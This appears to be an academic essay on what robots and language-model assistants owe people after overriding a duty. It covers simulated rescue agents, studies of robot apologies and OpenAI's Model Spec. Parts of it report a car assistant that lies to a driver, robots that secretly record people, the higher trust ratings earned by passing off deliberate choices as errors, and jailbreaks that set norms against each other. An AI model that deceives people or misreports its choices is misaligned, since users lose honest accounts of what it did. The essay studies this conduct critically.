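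In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built the robot and tested it in a simulated world with a river and a narrow bridge. One neural network learned to deliver packages and another learned to rescue people from the water. A third predicts which moves would push someone off the bridge, and the robot uses it to block those moves. The judge taught the robot that rescuing someone outranks not pushing anyone. When the two conflict, the rescue network takes control and the robot stops blocking moves that would push someone off the bridge.

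In 1,000 test episodes, the robot always delivered its package. Someone fell into the water in 631 episodes, and the robot carried out a rescue in each of them. It detected a conflict between its two duties in 44 episodes and pushed someone off the bridge 44 times. It therefore seems to have pushed people only when a rescue took priority.

At least some of these overrides were unnecessary. Dargasz also trained an agent on a single reward that combined deliveries, rescues and a penalty for pushing. Someone was in the water in 874 of its 1,000 episodes, and it rescued them every time without pushing anyone. It had learned to wait one step for the person on the bridge to move on, because it could still reach the drowning person in time. The reason-based robot instead finds a conflict whenever no single next move satisfies both duties, even if a short delay would. An agent that looked further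 ahead would have fewer overrides to make up for.

The robot's ranking also doesn't account for probability. In another test, every episode began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision pushed the person off the bridge half the time.

| Chance of drowning at each step | Pushes in 1,000 episodes | Successful rescues |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 456 | 761 |
| 30% | 450 | 413 |

When the risk of drowning was higher, the robot pushed people more often than it completed a rescue, but it kept the same priority. Dargasz defends this by arguing that the judge doesn't know the probabilities. Ross would have wanted an agent that knew the probabilities to take them into account.

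After pushing someone, the robot tends to rescue that person first, which looks like reparation. Dargasz traces this to the rescue network's reward, which it gets only when nobody is left in the water. The network therefore learned to start with the nearest person, who is often the one the robot has just pushed. This was a mistake by the judge's standard, which required the robot to start with whoever fell in first.

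At every step, the robot works out its obligations afresh from whether someone is on the bridge and whether someone is in the water, so the defeated reason has no influence on the rescue. The defeat's only lasting effect is that the reason against pushing will be overridden in every later conflict with the reason to rescue, which makes future overrides more predictable.

The simulation already sends a signal whenever the robot pushes someone, so a designer could have the robot save this as a third fact. The judge could then teach it to apologise. Enforcing this new rule would take more than blocking bad moves, since blocking can't make the robot speak. The robot also never clearly breaks an obligation to apologise "eventually", because it could always apologise later. Computer scientists call such a requirement a liveness property, in contrast to a safety property such as never pushing anyone.

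An apology would need its own trained network, like the one for rescues, and the designer would have to decide what an apology may interrupt. In one test, a person was stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. The robot took the shortest route to the person, although a slightly longer one would have let it deliver its package on the way. If it treated apologies the same way, it would abandon a delivery to make an apology that could easily have waited.

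### Protecting a commitment

Planning agents keep a list of tasks and revise it when something changes. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five such agents in a simulated search and rescue. A user assigns each agent one victim, but the agent may come across others on the way. A norm forbids entering hazardous areas.

The important comparison is between two agents that avoid hazards and stop for other victims. The "utilitarian-deontic" agent detours whenever doing so increases its utility. The "dutiful" agent also checks that it can still reach the assigned victim in time. In one example, the user assigns the agent to rescue John, and the agent passes near another victim, Sheila. The utilitarian-deontic agent picks up Sheila and misses John's deadline. The dutiful agent leaves Sheila, rescues John and then picks up a third victim, Max.

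Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five agents on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map had five victims, each with a deadline of 45 time units. The agent could carry two victims at once. These are the results when entering a hazardous area broke the norm but took no extra time.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assignment | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
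| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent rescued its assigned victim as often as the deontic agent, which never stops for anyone else. It also rescued more people in total than the utilitarian-deontic agent, with 1.540 per map compared with 1.361. When hazards slowed the agents down, the amoral agent's rate of rescuing its assigned victim fell to 72.6%, while the deontic and dutiful agents stayed at 81.3% and 81.2%.

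Protecting the commitment seems to have had no downside, but this is partly because of how the other agent calculates utility. It adds 50 points for a victim on board and subtracts 1 for each unit of time and 100 for each death. Collecting Sheila from five cells away therefore gains 50 − 5 = 45 points if nobody dies on the way. The calculation stops once she is on board, so it leaves out the 100 points the agent will lose if John dies later, and the agent hasn't judged Sheila to be more important than him. A utilitarian agent that looked further ahead might have protected John too, without any concept of a commitment.

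The dutiful agent is also stricter than Ross. It never gives up a reachable assigned victim, even to save two others. It avoids letting John down, so it has less to make up for, but it has no way to make up for a failure when one happens. The assigned victim was not rescued in almost a fifth of the missions, and none of the published rules has the agent tell the user why.

The agent's task list would be a convenient place to put a residual obligation. When the agent makes a detour, it puts the detour at the front of the list and rebuilds the rest. A designer could have it add "tell the user that John was not rescued, and why" whenever a detour makes John's rescue impossible. The task would stay on the list until the agent had done it and then be removed, which avoids the endless repetition that some of the deontic logics allow. The designer would only have to make sure that the agent didn't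 delete the task when it rebuilt the list for a second detour.

### Guilt variables

A designer could also imitate the feeling that an override leaves behind. Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam did something like this in 2009 with their "ethical adaptor" for armed military robots. The adaptor keeps a number that represents guilt and restricts which weapons the robot may use as that number rises.

Unlike the bridge robot's two facts, a guilt variable lets past overrides affect later decisions. It makes the robot more cautious, but doesn't require it to make amends. Suppose a care robot's guilt rose by 1 each time it notified a nurse against a resident's wishes, and at 3 it had to ask the manager before doing so again. This might protect the fourth resident, but the robot would do nothing for the first three, and it couldn't identify them from a single number.

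Guilt of this kind could also penalize the robot for justified overrides. If all three residents would soon have been in severe pain, the robot had good reason to notify the nurse each time, and hesitating over the fourth resident could do harm. Such guilt is better suited to mistakes. For justified overrides, something closer to accounting than to guilt would work. The designer could keep a separate number for each person, raise it by the shortfall in the override record, and lower it once the robot has explained itself.

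### Comparing two runs that reach the same state

A tester can check whether an override leaves an agent with a residual obligation by comparing two runs that reach the same situation. In the first run, the resident objects and the robot notifies the nurse anyway. In the second, he asks the robot to fetch her. Ten minutes later, in both runs, he has taken his painkiller, the nurse has left and the robot is standing by the door with a full battery. The tester then gives both runs the same events and watches what the robot does. If its choices involve chance, the tester must repeat both runs many times and compare how often the robot takes each action.

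Only the world outside the robot should be the same in both runs. Making the robot's memory the same too would erase any record of the override, which the test is meant to detect.

The published designs allow us to predict some results.

| Agent | Run with an override | Run without one | Difference afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge robot | Pushes someone into the water on the way to a rescue | The same person falls into the same spot | None |
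| Utilitarian-deontic rescuer | Collects Sheila, and John's deadline passes | Collects Sheila when John was already out of reach | None |
| Care robot with a guilt variable | Notifies the nurse against the resident's wishes | Notifies her at his request | More cautious in the first run, but does nothing for him |
| Care robot with an override record and a rule to explain overrides | Notifies the nurse against the resident's wishes | Notifies her at his request | Explains in the first run only |

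A difference in behavior isn't enough to show that the agent is acting on a residual obligation, as the guilt variable illustrates. The dutiful rescuer is another example. It records whether it has already made a detour for an extra victim, and it makes at most one per mission. Two dutiful agents in the same place may therefore treat the next victim differently, although neither has let anyone down. The tester has to check that the difference consists of doing something for the person whose claim the agent overrode, and that the agent stops once it has done so.

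A robot can also explain itself and still fail the test. If a rule requires an explanation after every notification, the robot explains itself in both runs, so the resident's objection makes no difference.

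## Explaining, redirecting and repairing: what studies with people show

A care robot that knows it overrode a resident's wishes still has to explain this truthfully and in a way he understands. If an explanation isn't enough, the robot can redirect him to someone who can help, or try to repair the damage by apologising, compensating him or undoing what it did. Researchers have tested parts of this with people, but most of the robots in their studies had made a mistake or received an improper order. Few had let someone down for a good reason, so the results apply only loosely to overridden duties.

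### Explaining

Suppose the resident asks why the nurse came. The robot could truthfully answer that he had gone four hours without his painkiller, which caused it to notify her. It could also answer that he would soon have been in a lot of pain, and that preventing this mattered more than keeping his refusal private. Only the second answer justifies the decision, because it gives the overriding duty.

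Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, sets out a common classification of what people say when accused of wrongdoing. An apology admits that the speaker did the act, that it was wrong and that the speaker is responsible. An excuse denies the responsibility, a justification denies that the act was wrong, and a denial rejects the accusation altogether. On this classification, a robot that was right to override a duty should offer a justification, because an apology would falsely admit that the act was wrong.

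Scheutz and Malle's *Think and Do the Right Thing* describes an elder-care robot that needs to justify breaking a rule. Its patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks for medication. The robot must get a supervisor's permission first, but the wireless connection is down, and it knows that the drug would do no harm. Scheutz and Malle suggest that a human carer's decision would depend partly on whether the carer could justify breaking the rule to the supervisor afterwards. They had begun to extend their robot software to handle such cases. If the robot performs a forbidden action because refraining would be worse, it keeps the action on its list of forbidden actions and logs where it considered an override. This provides most of the information an override record needs, but a designer would have to add whom the robot let down and by how much.

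The program described in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) could turn such a record into sentences. It answers "why" questions by comparing what the agent did with what it could have done, and it can report how far the agent violated each of its rules.

Some evidence suggests that people want a robot to justify its action, not just explain what caused it. In 2023, Malle and Phillips tested robots in dilemmas where acting and not acting could each violate a norm. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, report that robots preserved trust and reduced blame when they appealed to a moral principle, but not when they gave a correct causal explanation.

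*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* had a robot explain morally ambiguous behaviour as good for itself, good for others, morally good, logical or normal. When people watched the robot on video, the choice of explanation made no significant difference to their judgments. When the robot was in the room, calling the behaviour normal reduced the responsibility that people assigned to the robot, but only when the behaviour concerned liberty and oppression. These results seem to conflict with Malle and Phillips's, but the two may be compatible. All five explanations gave a reason for acting, so the study compared kinds of reason, not reasons with mere causes.

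The experiment closest to an override had less encouraging results. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants went on a simulated military mission with a human or robotic partner, who led the way and warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and taken the fastest route despite the risk. Participants rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it cared about their interests) and its integrity (whether it followed acceptable principles). Admitting an error repaired all three ratings, while explaining a choice repaired only the ability rating. It made no difference whether the partner was a human or a robot.

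Every override is a choice, so a care robot that explains one honestly may not fully restore a resident's trust. But the resident may judge the care robot more kindly than participants judged their partner in the experiment, because the robot calls the nurse for his own good, whereas the partner put the mission ahead of the participant's safety. The participants' judgment seems reasonable, since a partner that knowingly exposes you to danger does give your safety less weight than you might have hoped.

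None of these experiments settles whether the robot should also name the duty it overrode. In Kox and colleagues' study, the partner mentioned the risk it had taken, but no participants heard the same choice explained without mention of the risk. The nearest evidence comes from research on mistakes, which *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews. It cites a study in which the most effective apology acknowledged the inconvenience to the user, while a less effective one mentioned only a "mishap". The two apologies may also have differed in other ways.

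Naming the overridden duty lets a person correct the robot's misunderstandings, which is a better reason for doing it than trust. A resident who hears only about his pain can't tell whether the robot weighed his objection or never registered it. If the robot says, "You asked me not to tell her," he might reply that he didn't mind a nurse knowing, but didn't want that particular nurse to know.

A justification also has to be plausible coming from a robot. Vonasch and colleagues studied a suspiciously generous offer of a cookie plus $2. The human or robot making the offer explained that it had already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, which made them suspect hidden risks, trust the robot less and turn the offer down more often. Harland and colleagues describe a similar result for mistakes. A robot that blamed unclear sensor information regained some trust,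 but one that claimed to have been "confused for a moment" did worse than one that gave no explanation. So a care robot should probably not say that it called the nurse because it was worried.

People may also want a justification when the robot has not intervened. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues found in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015) that people generally thought it permissible for a human to sacrifice one person to save several, but blamed the human more for doing it than for doing nothing. In Kox and colleagues' summary of the findings for robots, people blamed the robot for failing to act. A runaway trolley dilemma is very different from a missed painkiller, but if the pattern carries over, a robot that respects a refusal and lets the resident suffer may have more to explain than one that calls the nurse.

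Some overrides may be too hard to justify, however well the robot explains them. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, participants considered different kinds of robot deception and offered the fewest justifications for a robot that hid one of its own capacities, for example by secretly recording someone. They were also most likely in this case to hold someone other than the robot partly responsible. If a care home's robots secretly film residents for safety, a good explanation afterwards probably won't make up for having hidden the camera.

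### Redirecting

Sometimes the person let down still needs help that the robot can't give. Suppose it has promised to take a resident for a walk but has to stay with someone who has fallen. It should tell the resident that it can't come and why, and offer an alternative, such as going with a member of staff who is free or taking the walk later in the day.

To study how robots should decline requests, Hanson and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty, full of water or full of hot coffee, so the nine requests varied in how wrong they were and how hard they were for the robot. Each participant watched three of the requests and chose the best of four refusals for each.

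| Refusal | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moral reason only | 132 | 45% |
| Moral reason and the robot's physical limits | 126 | 43% |
| No reason | 20 | 7% |
| Physical limits only | 13 | 4% |

Participants therefore wanted the moral reason 89% of the time. Hanson and colleagues found extremely strong evidence that neither the wrongness of the request nor its difficulty affected the choice. Those who wanted only the moral reason often thought that mentioning the robot's limits weakened that reason. One objected that the robot's ability to throw should not decide whether it throws liquid on people. Other participants wanted to know the limits because a user might later ask the robot to throw something away.

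This practical reason matters more for redirecting, because someone who knows what the robot can't do knows when to ask somebody else. The experiment probably understates this benefit, because Hanson and colleagues had already told participants what the robot found difficult, so the refusals gave them no new information about it. The woman waiting for her walk also differs from the person in the videos, since she has asked for nothing wrong and the robot has made her a promise. None of the four refusals offered an alternative, so the experiment can't show how much one would help her.

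*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes that a refusal should also make clear whether the user can override it, and what liability the user would take on by doing so. Under its scheme, users could override a refusal if the machine classified the order as unethical, antisocial, illegal or unsafe for the user, but not if the order was impossible or unsafe for the surroundings. If the refusal protected the machine itself or its efficiency, they could override it only in an emergency.

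This gives the user too much power when someone else has a claim on the robot. The woman waiting for her walk shouldn't be able to order the robot away from the man who has fallen, even if its reason for staying is ethical. He is the one who could release it, by saying he is all right. She can release the robot from its promise to her, which would also settle the matter.

Redirecting fails when the promised help doesn't arrive. *Responsible (use of) AI* describes a hypothetical rescue robot that tells a victim it wants to help but then drives past, because it has no authority to leave its programmed route. The victim would probably have preferred that it say nothing. The paper cites research by Lyons and colleagues in which robots benefited most from expressing good intentions when they had the most freedom to act on them. A robot that has to leave one victim for another should therefore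 promise the first one help only if it has arranged it.

Kureha raises a related problem. When a robot reports an error to its developers, the person it let down can't tell whether anyone corrects the error, and may wrongly assume that someone has. A care robot that refers a complaint to the manager could avoid this by checking whether the manager has dealt with it and telling the resident. Until it does, it has only partly met its own obligation.

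### Apologising

Harland and colleagues reviewed studies of apologies by AI systems from 2020 to 2023. They list twelve components of an apology, such as accepting responsibility, promising reform and offering repair. To apologise, a system must be able to work out what it is responsible for, explain what happened and change its behaviour. Unless a user complains, it must also notice that something has gone wrong.

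The reviewed studies give mixed results, but a few patterns recur. Messages that included "sorry" earned more trust than the same messages without it. Accepting responsibility usually worked better than blaming someone else, and denial was usually among the worst strategies. In one experiment, which measured behaviour as well as opinions, an industrial robot moved suddenly and collided with participants. Those who received an apology recovered faster and reacted less strongly when the robot moved unexpectedly again.

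Results for denial were similar in a later laboratory study, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's *Would You Trust Me Now?*. Denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation, whether the robot had seemed incompetent or lacking in integrity. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) suggest that results vary because people differ in how much of a mind they think a robot has. An apology may mean more to someone who thinks robots can have emotions.

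Making a robot more expressive may not help. *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes*, on the Criminal Law Library Blog, describes a 2026 study by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues of people working with expressive and expressionless robots. The researchers report in IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says* that people tended to treat an expressive robot's mistake as a social violation instead of a malfunction. Closer teamwork with the expressive robot predicted a rise in the hormone oxytocin, which predicted a fall in trust. A sorrowful face might therefore make a robot's offence seem more personal.

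All these studies concern mistakes or misconduct. Harland and colleagues illustrate the components of an apology with an imagined server who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at a phone. The table compares nine of those components in the server's case with what a care robot could honestly say after rightly notifying the nurse.

| Component | Server who spilled the coffee | Robot that rightly notified the nurse |
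|---|---|---|
| Cue | Says "sorry" | Can say it in sympathy, though the resident may hear an admission of fault |
| Responsibility | Admits to carelessness | Says that it made the decision |
| Affirmation | Mentions the damaged book and the interrupted reading | Says that it acted against his request |
| Explanation | Was checking the phone | He would soon have been in a lot of pain |
| Moral admission | It was irresponsible | None, since the decision was right |
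| Regret | Feels awful | Says that his objection counted against notifying her |
| Reform | Will put the phone away | Can offer to warn him earlier, but not to stay silent next time |
| Repair | Will replace the book | Can ask what else he wants the nurse to know |
| Petition | Asks for forgiveness | None, since there is nothing to forgive |

In its message, the robot acknowledges what the resident lost because of its choice, without admitting wrongdoing. It might say, "I told the nurse about your painkiller, although you asked me not to, because you would soon have been in a lot of pain. Next time I can warn you an hour before I call her." If the robot had misread the clock and called the nurse three hours early, it would also have to say that this was a mistake, and most of the components in the middle column would then apply.

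### Trust ratings and what the robot owes

The review includes a 2023 experiment by Rogers and colleagues in which the overridden duty seems to be honesty. A driver in an emergency is likely to take risks, so the car's voice assistant falsely reports police ahead and advises staying under 20 mph. The assistant then tries to regain the driver's trust. An apology conceding that the lie was morally wrong did worst. According to Harland and colleagues, the best strategy was to neither admit the lie nor apologise. Elsewhere in the review, they report that an apology with an explanation did better than not admitting the lie, which is hard to reconcile with that ranking.

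Rogers and colleagues suggest that the moral admission clashed with drivers' belief that a car is not a moral agent, and so made what had looked like a malfunction look like a moral violation. The assistant may also have been mistaken to admit a moral wrong. If the lie was justified, it should have told the driver that it had lied and why, without calling the lie wrong. Many people would doubt that the lie was justified, since the assistant could have told the driver to slow down.

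A designer who went by the ratings alone would have the car say nothing about its false report. But a driver who hears no admission can mistake the false report for a technical fault, and so may trust the car only because they don't know what it did. Kox and colleagues' results create a similar temptation, because a robot could get better ratings by passing off its choices as errors. Neither result shows that the driver or the teammate wasn't owed the truth.

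Higher trust isn't always better. Harland and colleagues warn that apologies can lead people to rely on a system too much. In one study they cite, a robot that blamed the user was bad at regaining trust but reduced inappropriate compliance with its advice. A resident who learns that the robot will report some refusals ought to trust it less with secrets. Asking him what he thinks the robot would do next time, and comparing his answer with what it would actually do, would be more informative than measuring how much he trusts it.

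Ratings are still useful for choosing between honest messages. If two explanations are equally accurate and one leaves residents confused or upset, the robot should use the other. Ratings can also show when a well-meant phrase sounds ridiculous coming from a machine.

### Can a machine apologise?

Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can't apologise at all. They first contrast the recorded apology that a bank plays to callers on hold with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology. This is the weightiest kind of apology and has twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility, sharing the moral principles at stake, committing to reform and feeling appropriate emotions. Chatbots lack most of these. But many genuine human apologies also fall short of Smith's ideal, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments.

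One argument is about language. Apologising is an act, like an umpire's call, and not just a report of a fact. It also requires first-person attitudes, which a system doesn't acquire by repeating other people's first-person sentences. Their other argument is about morality. Someone who accepts an apology treats the offender as accountable and able to commit to behaving better, and Magnus and colleagues think that chatbots are neither. Chatbots also tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether the complaint is justified or not. When one user opened a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that an earlier answer had cost them $130, Copilot replied that it was really sorry and then asked what the topic had been.

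Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologised usually teaches users nothing except about an imaginary character. They accept that treating a chatbot's statements as if they were assertions can be useful, because users may learn something about the world. They make an exception for a system that apologised more for graver mistakes and declined to apologise when it had made none, since its apologies would carry information.

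An agent with an override record could partly achieve this. It would acknowledge an override only when one had happened, and it could say more when the person's claim was stronger. Most of what the care robot says in the table is also factual, and it can report facts whether or not it can apologise. The objection applies most strongly to "sorry" and expressions of regret, which the robot can leave out.

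Kureha worries more that people may hold a robot responsible when it apologises and overlook the developers or operators who are at fault. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech, the company apologised, which Kureha thinks was appropriate. But when the android Erica says sorry for mishearing someone, nobody has done anything seriously wrong and little harm follows. People also accept apologies from humans who aren't to blame, such as agents paid to apologise for their clients. Kureha concludes that some robot apologies are permissible, depending on how serious the human fault is, how much users actually blame the robot and how the apology affects their behaviour. Young children need particular care because they may not distinguish fiction from reality.

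Kureha opens by arguing that it is morally impermissible for AI to apologise. Harland and colleagues cite this as Kureha's position, but the rest of Kureha's paper limits it. Kureha agrees with Magnus and colleagues that current machines can't apologise on their own account, and asks whether people may make them produce apologies, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

After a justified override, the people who make and run the robot may have done nothing wrong, so an apology from the robot may not shift blame away from anyone. But it could if bad design caused the conflict. For example, if the robot had to call the nurse only because its software skipped the morning reminder, its apology could hide the manufacturer's fault. The resident would be better served by learning who is responsible and how to complain.

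### Compensation and undoing

Magnus and colleagues cite a 2010 study of service robots in which people who cared about their relationship with the provider responded particularly well to an apology, while those with a more utilitarian outlook responded better to compensation. A robot that doesn't know which a person would prefer could ask. For the woman who missed her walk, compensation might be a longer walk the next day.

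Undoing the original decision seems like the most complete repair, but it can leave a lot behind. Wong and Rieder (2025), in *When Algorithms Fail*, discuss the exam grades controversy involving Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which had lasting effects on students and teachers in Bangladesh. They argue that neither withdrawing a harmful system nor reversing its decisions is enough. Drawing on the philosopher Margaret Walker, they set out six parts of what they call moral repair:

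- identify those responsible, including whoever authorised the system, and hold them to account
- have them acknowledge and address the harm, for example with compensation, apologies and assurances that it won't happen again
- reaffirm the moral standards that the system's failure called into question
- restore people's confidence that designers will respect those standards
- rebuild reasonable hope that the people who uphold the standards deserve trust
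- reconnect those who did wrong with those they harmed, as far as possible.

Wong and Rieder have serious wrongs in mind, and the whole process would be absurd after one justified call to a nurse. The robot also can't promise not to do it again, because it should make the same choice in the same situation. Reaffirming the standard does fit, and the robot can do this by naming the duty it overrode. If it tells the resident that it normally keeps his refusals private, he learns that the duty still holds and that he can appeal to it.

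The full process matters when many overrides turn out to be unjustified. Suppose a care home finds that its robots have overestimated how soon missed doses cause pain, and have called nurses against residents' wishes hundreds of times without good reason. Correcting the estimate would protect residents in future but would not help those already affected. The home could use the override records to find them, and its managers, not the robots, would have to explain what went wrong and apologise.

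## Residual obligations in language-model assistants

The developer of a language-model assistant such as ChatGPT trains it to prefer some answers to others. Any weighing of duties happens among billions of learned numbers, not in a table of duty scores. But the assistant still often overrides duties. If someone asks for the full lyrics of a new song, it should decline because respect for the songwriter overrides its ordinary duty to help the person asking.

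Most refusals leave the assistant with little residual obligation, because nobody has a claim to help that the assistant ought not to give. Someone who asks how to multiply a dangerous virus, for example, is not owed an apology. But the assistant can owe something to a user who relies on it to do a job. Suppose a manager asks for summaries of ten contracts, and the assistant skips one because it contains an employee's medical details. The assistant may not owe her that summary, but it should tell her that the summary is missing, since she might otherwise sign the contract without reading it.

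### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and finally default guidelines.

OpenAI calls an instruction that is overridden by a higher one "not applicable" and wants the model to ignore it in most cases. In deontic logic terms, the higher instruction cancels the lower one instead of overshadowing it, so under this rule the lower one leaves no obligation behind. Yet in many of OpenAI's examples, the model still has something to do. In one, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to get an insurance claim approved faster. The model should decline and offer to explain how to appeal the insurer's decision or find a patient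 advocate. OpenAI marks a reply of only "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation.

The user's goal of filing the insurance claim was never forbidden, so the assistant can still help with it after the refusal. Helping in another way is more like finishing an interrupted task than making up for having refused.

| Situation | What the model should do | How OpenAI presents it |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants forbidden help with a permissible goal | Decline and suggest other ways to help | As part of being helpful |
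| The information is dangerous but has legitimate uses | Give neutral facts without detailed instructions, and perhaps suggest alternatives | The alternatives are optional |
| Local law makes the model leave something out | State what kind of information is missing and why, in every answer | As a strict requirement that protects users' ability to form their own opinions |
| Part of the task is beyond the model's abilities | Say so, then do the rest | As part of following instructions |
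| The user clearly intends harm | Refuse | A bare refusal is enough |

The rule about local law comes closest to a duty to explain, since it applies to every such answer, whether or not the user would find the explanation useful. Elsewhere, OpenAI mostly presents offering alternatives as a way to be useful, which fits its description of the assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers.

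Some of the alternatives that assistants offer mainly serve someone other than the user. When a customer asks a shop's assistant for a competitor's product, OpenAI recommends saying no and offering the shop's own. In another example, a developer has told a maths tutor not to give pupils the solution. When a pupil demands it, the tutor suggests working through the problem together. This is good teaching, but the tutor never tells the pupil that it has refused.

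OpenAI also uses the term "safe completion" for an answer that helps as far as it safely can. For example, when a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb, the model should say it can't give instructions because they could cause harm, then outline how engineers approach remote activation in harmless products. This answer contains a refusal, a reason and an alternative, which is everything the care robot might owe the resident. But it would be strange to say the model owes these things to someone who wants to build a bomb.

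OpenAI also limits what a model could do for anyone other than its user by allowing it to pursue only goals that its instructions entail. The model may advise a user about a difficult colleague, but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. Suppose an assistant cancels its user's meeting because he has to go to hospital, and the other person has already travelled for two hours. The assistant can draft an apology and suggest sending it, but if its instructions don't cover sending one, the user has to decide whether to send it, which seems right because the appointment was his.

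### The October 2026 revision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does, and care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected. Either value could support giving an explanation to someone the model has let down.

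The new examples include a case much closer to Ross's broken appointment. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a traveller who tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, so it has to admit that it failed and ask whether the traveller will pay. Honesty overrides the instruction, but the traveller, who was relying on ChatGPT, still gets a truthful report and the chance to decide what to do next.

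In another example, a user asks ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, then later asks for a chocolate fondant. A user's later instruction normally replaces an earlier one, but here the earlier one keeps some force. ChatGPT should first check whether the user wants to make an exception, and place the order if they say yes. If the user orders cupcakes for a child's class, it should place the order without checking, because the earlier request didn't cover that. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, would let users make such requests more binding.

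Sometimes a full explanation would itself violate a duty. In a third example, a user tells ChatGPT in private about a pregnancy, then asks it to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should mention dietary restrictions but not the pregnancy. A colleague who chose the original restaurant gets a true but incomplete reason. The care robot might face the same problem if it broke a promise to one resident because of another's medical emergency.

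The revision also lets users override the rule that a model should limit and report its side effects. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this rule is now a user-level principle, whereas in 2025 it was one of OpenAI's fixed rules. A user can reasonably give up their own claim to hear about side effects, but not the claims of other people harmed by them. OpenAI's other rules on harm would have to protect those people.

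thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If every value supports the same answer, the example contains no overridden duty and can't show what to do about one.

thezvi also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. A model trained for good character might explain a refusal because a considerate person would. This resembles the view that only ordinary obligations remain after an override, and it would not need a separate rule for explaining refusals.

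These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, which may differ from how the models actually behave. *SpecEval* (2025) points to significant gaps between the two. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with its Model Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. These overall scores don't show how often a model tells users what it has left out.

### Learning a value or a surface pattern

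A model shown many examples of considerate refusals may still learn the wrong thing from them. Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark to test for this kind of mistake. In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and all of these doctors happen to be in family medicine. An assistant that understood what the patient valued would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned only the surface pattern would recommend family doctors.

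The benchmark shows a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which a value always appears with the same trivial feature. For instance, the user might always prefer an agent that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects its errors and behaves the same way with everyone. The test then swaps the trivial features, so that the agent that avoids harm behaves the same way with everyone and the one that corrects its errors adapts to its users. The model has to predict which agent the user would choose.

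Ashkinaze and colleagues used six of Ross's duties, including reparation, and five values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. They combined these with 20 trivial features and eight fields, such as healthcare and law, to produce 12,000 test questions. The nine models they tested followed the duty or value 30% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. All nine did worse than chance, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Instructing the models to follow the duty or value helped, but not enough to reach 50%.

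The models were not clearly wrong, because the user's earlier choices fit both explanations equally well. The idea that an assistant should favor the explanation based on the value is a reasonable moral assumption, but still an assumption. The benchmark also measures whether a model can predict that a user cares about reparation, not whether the model would make amends itself.

The result should worry a developer who trains a model on examples of good refusals that all include "I understand this is frustrating". The model may learn the phrase without the concern for the user that it expresses. The comparison is loose because the benchmark puts its examples in the prompt instead of using them for training.

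### Whether models weigh duties at all

An assistant that doesn't detect a conflict between duties has no reason to acknowledge the duty it overrides. Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) that language models lack a robust ability to detect such conflicts and resolve them rationally.

To teach language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, developers often have people compare several answers to the same prompt and train a second model to predict which answers they prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Millière argues that this teaches the model to respond safely to particular prompts, but gives it no general way to work out which norm matters more in a new situation.

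Attackers exploit this weakness by setting the norms against each other. They might present a request for dangerous instructions as a plea for help, so that refusing seems unhelpful. Millière argues from moral psychology that people generally resist such tricks better, because they can override their first reaction by considering how relevant and strong each norm is. On this account, even models that reason before answering still have this weakness.

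If this is right, a model that acknowledges the value it overrode may only be giving another learned response. But the argument relies mainly on evidence from deliberate attacks. A model that a skilled attacker can fool may still weigh duties sensibly for an ordinary user, just as someone who has fallen for a scam can still give a friend good advice. The argument also dates from 2025, and OpenAI has since reported that its newer models follow the ranking of instructions better.

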